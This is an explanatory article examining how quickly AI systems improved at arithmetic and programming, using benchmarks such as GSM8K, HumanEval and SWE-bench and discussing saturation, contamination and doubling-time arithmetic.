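# How Fast AI Went from Basic Arithmetic to Outperforming Skilled Engineers, and the Evidence on Capability Doubling Times

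## The claim and what it would take to test it

AI systems that answer questions and write software improved a great deal between late 2022 and late 2026, most visibly in mathematics and programming. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that three years earlier AI "struggled with elementary school arithmetic problems" and could barely produce a line of code. Now some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing over almost all their coding to it. He published the essay on 26 January 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026). Amodei uses the comparison to support the argument that AI ability has risen smoothly for a decade and, if the rise continues, will exceed human ability at nearly everything within a few years.

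Testing the comparison requires a different kind of evidence for each of its three claims: where AI systems started, how they now compare with skilled engineers, and how fast they improved.

Checking the starting point requires the scores of named models from 2022 and 2023 on arithmetic and programming problems. The result depends heavily on the definition of "struggling", since a system that adds correctly six times in ten could be described as either able or unable to do arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, makes a similar but more careful comparison. It states that leading systems now pass licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software from simple prompts, which they could not do *reliably* when ChatGPT launched three years earlier. Amodei's essay is also inconsistent about the timing. In its discussion of jobs,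 AI goes from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all of the code in two years, not three.

Testing how AI compares with skilled engineers today requires people and AI systems to attempt the same tasks under stated conditions. Amodei's sentence about engineers is weaker evidence than it looks, since it only describes delegation. An engineer may delegate because checking code takes less time than typing it, even where her own version would have been better. A footnote in the essay does compare AI with people. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, did better than any candidate in the company's history on an interview test in performance engineering, which means making software run faster. However, this is only one test, and Anthropic, which sells the model, both chose the test and reported the result.

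The pace is the hardest of the three to establish. Measurements at two dates give an average rate of improvement, but they can't show whether growth was exponential, because a straight line and an exponential curve can both pass through the same two points. Showing exponential growth requires measuring a series of models on one scale, and doubling has to be meaningful on that scale.

### The systems and the tests

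A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text, including computer code. Developers first pre-train the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model processes the text, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections to reduce its errors. Developers then refine the model for particular uses, a stage called post-training.

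The post-training method that matters most for this subject is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, usually called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. In this version, the reward depends on an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its unit tests or a final number matches the correct answer. As Wiblin explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that worked.

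A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate working before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without this training answered "sugar cube" and gave a line-by-line justification. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before choosing the bean. The extra working uses more computing power for every question.

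An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through many steps on its own. The software that supplies the tools and manages the steps is called its scaffold. An agent's test score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, so a comparison between a chatbot from early 2023 and an agent from 2026 reflects changes in both.

Researchers compare AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data, so that the model can repeat an answer it could not have worked out. This tends to inflate the scores of newer models, whose developers gathered training data after the questions became public, which makes progress look faster than it was. Saturation occurs when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no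 longer separates them, so it hides further progress.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and judged 29 of them saturated. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error, the amount it would typically vary by chance. The index is near 1 when chance could easily explain the gap and near 0 when the top scores clearly differ.

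"Nearly half" is best read as a rough figure, since the exact count depends on how the method adjusts for a test's size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. On an invented test of 400 questions where the leader scores 95% and the fifth-placed model 92%, the index is 0.86 with 20 effective questions, which their scheme labels high saturation, but 0.05 with all 400, which it labels low. When they compared the two treatments, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band. The index can also be high when the leading models cluster at a low score, even though the test still has room for improvement.

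They also found that keeping the questions private did little to delay saturation. This is at most weak evidence that contamination matters less than people fear, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

### Three ways to outperform an engineer

The plainest sense of "outperform" is to score higher in a contest. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, enough for a gold medal. Programming contests allow the same kind of comparison. Every entrant gets the same problems, which have definite answers, so the ranking is hard to dispute. But the comparison is narrow, because engineers rarely receive problems that are so clearly defined.

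Another way to compare a person with an AI system is to give both the same open-ended task and the same number of hours, then judge whose result is better. The outcome can depend on the number of hours, since whoever leads after one hour may not lead after a week. It can also depend on which person takes part. Wiblin notes that the people whose working times AI systems are measured against are often new to the software. He suggests that someone who worked on it every day might finish some of the same tasks in a tenth of the time, and the AI system would look much less impressive by comparison.

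In another footnote, Amodei distinguishes writing code from doing an engineer's whole job, which also includes testing, managing files and environments, running cloud computers and revising products. He described the steps between the two in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. An AI system might write 90% of the lines of code, then all of them, then do 90% of an engineer's tasks from end to end, then all of today's tasks. Even then, engineers might move to higher-level work, and a 90% fall in demand for them would be a further step. Amodei said his forecast that AI would write 90% of the lines was "worlds apart" from the forecast of mass redundancy that people had heard.

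Patel illustrated the point with compilers, the programs that translate what engineers type into instructions a processor can run. Measured by lines of code, compilers have long written all software, but that is a poor measure of how much more an engineer gets done. Amodei agreed. The share of code that AI writes is therefore evidence of how much coding engineers delegate to it, but not of how much of their job it can do.

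Benchmarks probably overstate how close AI systems are to doing an engineer's job, because they need tasks that are self-contained and easy to mark. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that tasks at work depend on other tasks, goals shift along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic marking selects for clear-cut tasks, and that the resulting charts badly mislead readers about what AI can do in real work.

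The training method compounds the problem because reinforcement learning on checkable answers works best on the same clear-cut tasks. We would therefore expect AI systems to improve fastest where researchers can most easily measure them. The size of the gap between checkable tasks and others is disputed. Amodei told Patel that skills already carry over substantially from one to the other. He had a little doubt about work such as writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery, but almost none about end-to-end coding, which he expected within one or two years.

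### The arithmetic of doubling

If a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it stands at

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T).

Putting t = 12 gives the yearly growth factor, 2^(12/T). Small differences in T grow into large ones:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 35 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 512 times |
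| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times | 1,024 times |

The first two rows correspond to published estimates of how long it takes for the length of software tasks AI agents can complete to double. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about seven months, while Wiblin gives seven months up to the middle of 2024 and four since then. Over three years, doubling every seven months produces a 35-fold rise and doubling every four months a 512-fold rise, so "doubles every few months" is too vague to be very useful as a measurement.

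Anthropic's revenue is a clear example of the fastest row. Amodei told Patel that it went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Solving the formula for doubling time gives T = t / log₂(N/N₀), so a tenfold rise in 12 months means a doubling time of 12 / 3.32, or 3.6 months, and a ninefold rise means 3.8 months.

The same rearrangement shows why it matters that Amodei's start date varies. Suppose, for illustration, that coding ability had a proper unit and rose a hundredfold. The doubling time would be 5.4 months if the rise took three years and 3.6 months if it took two, so vagueness about when AI "could barely code" can change the estimate by a third.

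Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a line: log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/T. Charts of AI progress therefore usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which steady exponential growth appears as a straight line and a shortening doubling time as an upward bend. A straight stretch describes growth only in the months it covers. Wiblin calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 8,400% over five and a half months of 2026, and that naively extending that line would take it to the current output of the world economy in early 2028. Amodei told Patel that the revenue curve "can't go on forever".

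### What can double

Revenue can double because dollars have a true zero and $2 billion is twice $1 billion. The number of components on a computer chip, which anyone can count, can double for the same reason. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recalls that Gordon Moore, a cofounder of the chipmaker Intel, saw the density of components doubling roughly every year and predicted that this would continue, the observation now known as Moore's law.

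Test scores, by contrast, can't keep doubling. A score that has doubled from 45% to 90% can't double again. Error rates can keep halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. But a rise in score from 80% to 90% halves the error rate while increasing the score by only an eighth, so a writer can make the same two results look like fast or slow progress by choosing which measure to report.

The ratio between two models' test scores depends on the test-writer's choice of questions as much as on the models' ability. If an old model answers 20 of 100 hard questions correctly and a new one answers 40, the score has doubled. If the test also included 100 easy questions that both models get right, the same two models would score 120 and 140 out of 200, a rise of one sixth.

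Stringing benchmarks together does not solve the problem either. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that a harder test replaces each saturated one, and scores on the two are not comparable. In response, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Because time has a true zero, it is meaningful to say that a time horizon has doubled. Saying that capability has doubled requires a further assumption, that a system able to do tasks twice as long is twice as able, which time measurements cannot establish.

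On 5 November 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports the review's central estimate that, on well-defined tasks, the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This figure compares two rates of improvement and does not imply that Anthropic's models became twice as capable. A ratio of rates makes sense even on a scale with no true zero. For example, a day can warm twice as quickly as the day before, although 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C.

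## Tests of arithmetic and school mathematics

OpenAI tested its language model GPT-3 on arithmetic by showing it some solved examples and then giving it 2,000 random problems of each kind. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that it got 100% right on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition, about 25% at four digits and 9% to 10% at five. On two-digit multiplication it scored 29.2%. The model's size made a large difference. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a version with 13 billion got two-digit addition and subtraction right only half the time.

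To check whether GPT-3 had memorised its answers, the developers also searched its training data for the three-digit problems. They found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions, far too few to explain the scores. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a 1, which looks more like a calculation error than a recall error. Memory probably still helped, though. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier experiments, notes that models do better on numbers that appear often in text. GPT-3 was poor at adding large numbers in general but could manage a sum like 12345678 + 87654321.

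### Why models got sums wrong

Models struggle with arithmetic partly because of how they receive numbers. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into chunks, or tokens, which the model reads and writes one at a time. The tokenizer for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, cuts numbers into groups of three digits from the left, with any remainder at the end. So 7500 becomes 750 and 0, and 4600 becomes 460 and 0, but their sum, 12100, becomes 121 and 00. The chunks in the answer therefore cover different columns from the chunks in the question. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when the number of digits in each was a multiple of three, so that none were left over.

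An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) trained GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, on numbers already split into digits. GPT-2 then did well on the four- and five-digit sums that GPT-3 had failed, though it still could not do multiplication reliably. The comparison does not isolate the effect of tokenization, because GPT-2 had also been trained specifically in arithmetic.

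Carrying is a separate problem for language models. To multiply 47 × 36 on paper, we start with the units column, where 7 × 6 = 42, so we write 2 and carry 4. The tens column gives 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 45, and adding the carried 4 makes 49, so we write 9 and carry 4. The hundreds column gives 4 × 3 + 4 = 16, and the product is 1692. We write the leading 1 last. A language model writes from left to right, so if it has to answer at once, it must produce the 1 before it has written down any of the carries that determine it.

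*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) gives the general rule. Number the digits of the two factors, a and b, from the right, starting at 0. Column k then has the total sₖ, the sum of every product aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k. With a carry of rₖ₋₁ from the column to its right, the digit and the new carry are

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10 and rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋.

In long multiplication, carries make each digit of the answer depend on all the products in its own column and every column to its right. Multiplying two five-digit numbers involves 25 single-digit products, and the leading digit of the answer can depend on all of them. In *Close enough?* (2026), a small model's accuracy on multiplications of a given size fell steadily as the problems involved more carrying, except at one size that had too few carry-free problems to compare.

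Errors also compound. If a model gets each step of a 20-step calculation right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole calculation right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). For n steps, each with accuracy p, the success rate is pⁿ, which falls to one half at n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to half |
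|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Once accuracy is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can get through. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this to argue that small gains on short tasks can conceal large gains on long ones. The formula is only a guide, because the paper also found that accuracy per step changes over a long task and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes. But it describes well the carrying errors that Bie and colleagues studied. When a column adds up to 9 or 10, a model can easily carry when it shouldn't or fail to carry when it should, and these mistakes occurred largely at random and independently, as the formula assumes.

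### Word problems and written working

GSM8K is the standard test of school arithmetic word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had people write about 8,500 problems and reserved 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and the researchers thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one problem, the solver must work out how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and 16 people share them equally.

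The researchers trained a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters on GSM8K's practice problems. It solved 20.6% of the test when it wrote out its solutions and 5.2% when it had to answer immediately. In 2021 they also extended the trend across model sizes, holding the method fixed, and estimated that reaching 80% would take 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 had. They called this extrapolation naive. In December 2023, *TinyGSM* reported 81.5% from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using a different method. The model was trained on artificial problems with solutions written as short programs, and a second model chose among its answers.

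In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues achieved a large improvement without extra training. They put eight solved problems with written working before the question, and the model imitated the format. The table combines their GSM8K results for three models from 2022 with results from *Chain of Draft* (2025) for two models from 2024. The two studies used different prompts.

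| Model | Answer only | With written working |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2022 version) | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM, from Google | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Codex, from OpenAI | 19.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o, from OpenAI | 53.3% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic | 64.6% | 95.8% |

Every model here scored more than 30 points higher when it wrote out its working. That gain is as large as many differences between generations of models, so a comparison across years can mislead badly if only the older model had to answer at once.

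Wei and colleagues also tested why written working helps, using another Google model, LaMDA. Written working raised LaMDA's score from 6.5% to 14.3%. The model scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots instead, which gave it extra computation but no intermediate results, and 6.1% when it wrote the working after the answer. The benefit therefore seems to come from writing out the intermediate results before the answer. Small models gained nothing, and neither did GPT-3 on one-step problems.

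Correcting the models' arithmetic raised their GSM8K scores only slightly. When a program redid the sums in their written working, PaLM's score rose from 56.9% to 58.6% and GPT-3's from 46.9% to 49.6%. In a sample of 50 of LaMDA's wrong answers, just over half contained serious misunderstandings or incoherent reasoning. This evidence suggests that GSM8K mainly tested whether a model could turn a story into the right sequence of sums, and that a model with fairly sound arithmetic could still fail it.

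OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GSM8K scores of 57.1% for GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the first version of ChatGPT, and 92.0% for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. These scores should be compared with caution, because OpenAI had included some of GSM8K's practice problems in GPT-4's training data, and the report says that GPT-4 wrote out its working but not whether GPT-3.5 did.

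The difference in prompting probably explains little of the gap, since *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) lists 62% for GPT-3.5 and 91% for GPT-4 with both models writing out their steps. Scores may still have risen less abruptly than OpenAI's two figures suggest. *GPT-Fathom* (2023), which compares successive models under one prompting method, includes four that scored between 73% and 79%.

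Most GSM8K problems take two to four steps, according to *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), and errors compound across steps. If every problem took four equally hard steps, the rise in score from 57% to 92% would mean that accuracy per step rose from 87% to 98%. The error rate per step would have fallen about sixfold, from 13% to 2%.

### Long multiplication, with and without help

GPT-4 was much less impressive at plain multiplication. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports tests run between January and May 2023. On products of two three-digit numbers, GPT-4 got 59% right and ChatGPT got 55%, a gap of four points compared with 35 on word problems. Accuracy fell close to zero as the numbers grew towards five digits.

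Dziri and colleagues believed the weakness was fundamental. After they trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, it was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Training it on fully worked solutions did not fix this. When it multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size not in its training data, 82.3% of its correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working, so it was apparently often matching patterns rather than carrying out the method. They also proved that if each step has a fixed chance of error and the model rarely recovers from errors, failure becomes almost certain as problems get longer.

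The proof is sound on its assumptions, but it doesn't set a minimum error rate. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can handle a problem about ten times as long before it runs into the same difficulty. Later results fit this reading better than they fit a fixed barrier. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* reports that GPT-4, when it wrote out its working, multiplied two four-digit numbers correctly 77% of the time and two five-digit numbers 44% of the time, but almost never succeeded with longer numbers. By April 2026, the leading models in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) stayed above 50% up to eight digits, though they all failed at 15.

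*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The models did well at multiplication and division only when they could write 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation, which takes a lot of computing. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but couldn't check whether the commercial ones had used one, so they treat the scores as upper bounds.

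Without written working, progress has been slow. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) reports that most models now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications this way, but that five-digit ones are still too hard for the leading models. Dziri and colleagues measured 59% for GPT-4, so the limit seems to have moved by about one digit in three years, despite very rapid progress elsewhere. The two studies used different prompts and problems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the gain in arithmetic came from letting models write out their working, and much less from their getting better at calculating without it.

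Addition has improved more. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a small fraction of GPT-3's size, got at least 98.5% of simple additions right. Kreitner and colleagues also found addition close to solved. Bie and colleagues tested addition with numbers of up to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Every model they tested without a code tool became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most made some errors at only 20 digits. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025.

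Gemini did far better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. It still made mistakes occasionally, when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. For most practical purposes the score with tools is the one that matters, since engineers aren't expected to add 100-digit numbers in their heads. The results without tools are more useful as a warning that a model can be good at advanced mathematics and still be bad at simpler tasks, which is unusual in a person.

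### New and altered questions

GSM8K's questions have been public since 2021, so later models' scores may reflect contamination. Researchers can test for this by writing new problems of the same kind or by altering the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a test made up of new problems. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers picked 100 GSM8K questions at random and generated several sets of variants from them.

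The changes in two of the five sets barely hurt the models' scores, although any alteration should have hurt them badly if the models were mainly reciting answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 95.0% on the original 100 questions and 92.5% and 91.7% on these two sets. The small reasoning model o1-mini improved slightly, from 93.0% to 94.9% and 94.5%. Mathstral, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 80.0% on the originals and 82.9% and 74.0% on the two sets, so memorisation may have mattered more for some models than for others.

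Scores fell much further on other variants, to as low as 54.1% for GPT-4o-mini, 66.0% for o1-mini and 20.4% for Mathstral. These drops have more than one possible cause, so they don't prove that the models never understood the problems. Longer problems have more steps, and the chance of an error compounds with each one, which lowers scores even when no test questions have leaked into the training data. Distracting details may also contribute. *Language Model Behavior* notes that irrelevant information in a word problem lowered GPT-3's performance.

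The variants also reveal differences between models that saturation had hidden. GPT-4o-mini led o1-mini by two points on the original questions, but on one of the harder sets o1-mini led by 17 points, 89.1% to 72.4%.

### What the start date does to the speed

Amodei's comparison says AI struggled with elementary arithmetic in January 2023. That accurately describes the chatbot most people could use at the time. GPT-3.5 got more than four in ten GSM8K problems wrong, and ChatGPT missed nearly half of Dziri and colleagues' three-digit multiplications. Amodei's comparison is a poor description of how GPT-4 did on word problems two months later, but GPT-4 was hardly better than ChatGPT at multiplication.

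Those two months greatly change the apparent speed. The error rate on GSM8K fell from 43% with GPT-3.5 to 4.6% with GPT-4o in 2024, a factor of nine. Measured from GPT-4, it fell from 8% to 4.6%, a factor of less than two. Even the smaller factor is unreliable, because Cobbe and colleagues estimated that up to 2% of the problems were faulty, so a perfect score may not be possible. The improvement also began before January 2023. Codex with written working had reached 63.1% in 2022, higher than the score OpenAI later published for GPT-3.5. The claim reasonably describes what the public saw, but a rate of progress calculated from it would depend mostly on the choice of starting model and prompt.

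### From school sums to machine-checked proofs

The most striking results of late 2026 come from unsolved problems, which have no known answers that could have leaked into a model's training data. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its main mathematical library, certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

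Automatic checking makes a proof of this length credible. If each line independently had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, we would expect 17 errors, and the chance of having none would be about one in 24 million. Lean removes the problem by testing every step against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the core of the checker in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

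A proof like this is strong evidence of what AI can now contribute to mathematics, but it doesn't show much about how fast AI is improving. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, although he wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end. Nobody has published how many comparable problems AI systems tried and failed to solve, so there is no success rate to compare with an earlier one.

A checker also certifies only what someone has written in its language. For the Riemann Hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that the formal statement matched the standard one in Lean's library, according to ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か*. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports a mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found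 that the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

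## Tests of programming

Programming benchmarks also check answers automatically, but much less rigorously than Lean does. A unit test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It catches a mistake only if its writer thought to look for it, and it can reject good code that works in an unexpected way. Both weaknesses mattered more as the tasks grew from single functions to changes in large code bases.

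### Writing one function

HumanEval, introduced by Chen, Tworek and colleagues in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), became the standard early test. It has 164 short problems in the programming language Python. Each problem gives the model a function's name and a description of what the function should do. The model then writes the code, which must pass a set of unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average. In an easy problem, the model must write a function that adds one to every number in a list. In a hard one, it sees the code for a function that scrambles text by cycling its letters in groups of three, and must write a function that unscrambles the text. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because their model had trained on code from GitHub, a code-sharing site that already held solutions to many published problems.

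They scored models with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. To estimate it, they generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c attempts that passed, and averaged this quantity over all the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random all fail. If 50 of the 200 attempts pass, pass@10 is about 95%. With k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, so pass@1 is the share of attempts that succeed.

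Codex, which OpenAI trained on public code, scored 28.8% on pass@1, while GPT-3 scored 0%. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2%. If its chance of success had been 28.8% on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them in 100 attempts, so there must have been many problems it almost never got right. Its chance of success per attempt was 90% on the list problem and 0.5% on the unscrambling one.

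The score for 100 attempts also overstates the model's ability, because unit tests are used to pick out the attempt that worked, and programmers often have no such tests. Chen and colleagues measured the difference on a version of Codex with extra training. It solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests chose among 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when the researchers submitted the attempt that the model gave the highest average probability.

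In March 2023, OpenAI reported scores of 67.0% for GPT-4 and 48.1% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's score is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that AI could barely produce a line of code in early 2023. The model could already write a correct short function about half the time, though these were small exercises with clear instructions.

GPT-4's score also depended heavily on who ran the test and which scaffold they used. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists GPT-4 scores of 67%, 82%, 91% and 94.4%. The two highest were achieved with Reflexion and LATS, scaffolds that let the model revise its attempts. With LATS, GPT-3.5 reached 86.9%, almost 20 points more than OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 without a scaffold.

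HumanEval was close to saturated by 2024. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists GPT-4o and the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini at 94.5% each with the same scaffold. However, HumanEval's tests had passed some incorrect code. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes HumanEval+, which uses the same problems with many more unit tests and lowered models' pass@1 by up to 19.3%. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.5% to 86.0% on this stricter version.

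### Fixing bugs in real software

At work, a programmer more often has to find out why a large program goes wrong and change a few lines of it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from this kind of work. Users of open-source software report bugs in issues, and programmers submit fixes as pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from the repositories, or code stores, of 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved an issue, came with new tests, and ran without installation errors.

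Each of these became one task. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and must produce a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. The researchers then run tests that the model has not seen. Tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it check whether the patch solves the problem, while tests that passed both before and after check whether it has broken something else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test.

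The average issue is 195 words long and the average code base has 438,000 lines, while the average human fix changes 33 lines. Much of the difficulty is therefore finding where to make the change.

In the original 2023 paper, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, and GPT-3.5 solved 0.17%. These models were not agents. A keyword search chose which files to show them, and in almost half the tasks it found none of the files that needed changing. They also had only one attempt to write a patch in the right format, and more than half of Claude 2's patches could not be applied to the code. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human fix had changed, its score rose to 4.8%, so poor search explains only part of the low score.

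Better scaffolds made a much larger difference. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early search-based scaffold and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores improved significantly after it upgraded its scaffold and testing set-up in February 2026. SWE-bench's main ranking mixes many kinds of system, and its organisers keep a separate list for comparing the models themselves.

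In August 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a subset meant to exclude unfair tasks. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewers per task. They judged that 38.3% had descriptions too vague to work from and that 61.1% had tests that might reject a correct solution. In one task, the hidden test required a warning message with exact wording that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI discarded every task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the sample, and chose 500 from the rest.

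After this cleaning, GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the Verified set, using the best open-source scaffold OpenAI tried. The Verified set had a larger share of quick tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that flawed tasks in the original benchmark had lowered the model's score.

Charts that run from Claude 2's 1.96% to the scores of 2026 therefore combine results from two different tests. As a rough correction, if about 68% of the original tasks were unfair and Claude 2 solved none of those, it solved about 6% of the fair ones, which is three times its published score but still very low.

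Most of the Verified tasks are also small. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a developer who knew what to do less than 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour, so a model could score 91% without solving any of those 45.

*Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 Tops Coding Benchmarks, Beats GPT-5.1* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified in November 2025, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 77.9% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 76.2%. Progress had slowed by then. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) put the best score at the same 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

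### Broken tasks and leaked answers

OpenAI suspected that the slowdown came from the tasks rather than the models. It took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not reliably solved in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test, for example, required a function named "get_annotation", which does not appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

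About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above Claude Opus 4.5's score.

Models did pass some of these tasks, however, because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning used information about that setting from a later version of the software.

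OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task to find out what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the human fix, or the exact wording of the description, for at least some tasks. Gemini did so in one case when given little more than the task's identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers and had up to 15 turns to adapt its questions, so it could have revealed some of the answers, although OpenAI used another model to check for this in the worst cases. The experiment is good evidence that the answers had leaked into training, but it does not measure how many points the leak added to any model's score.

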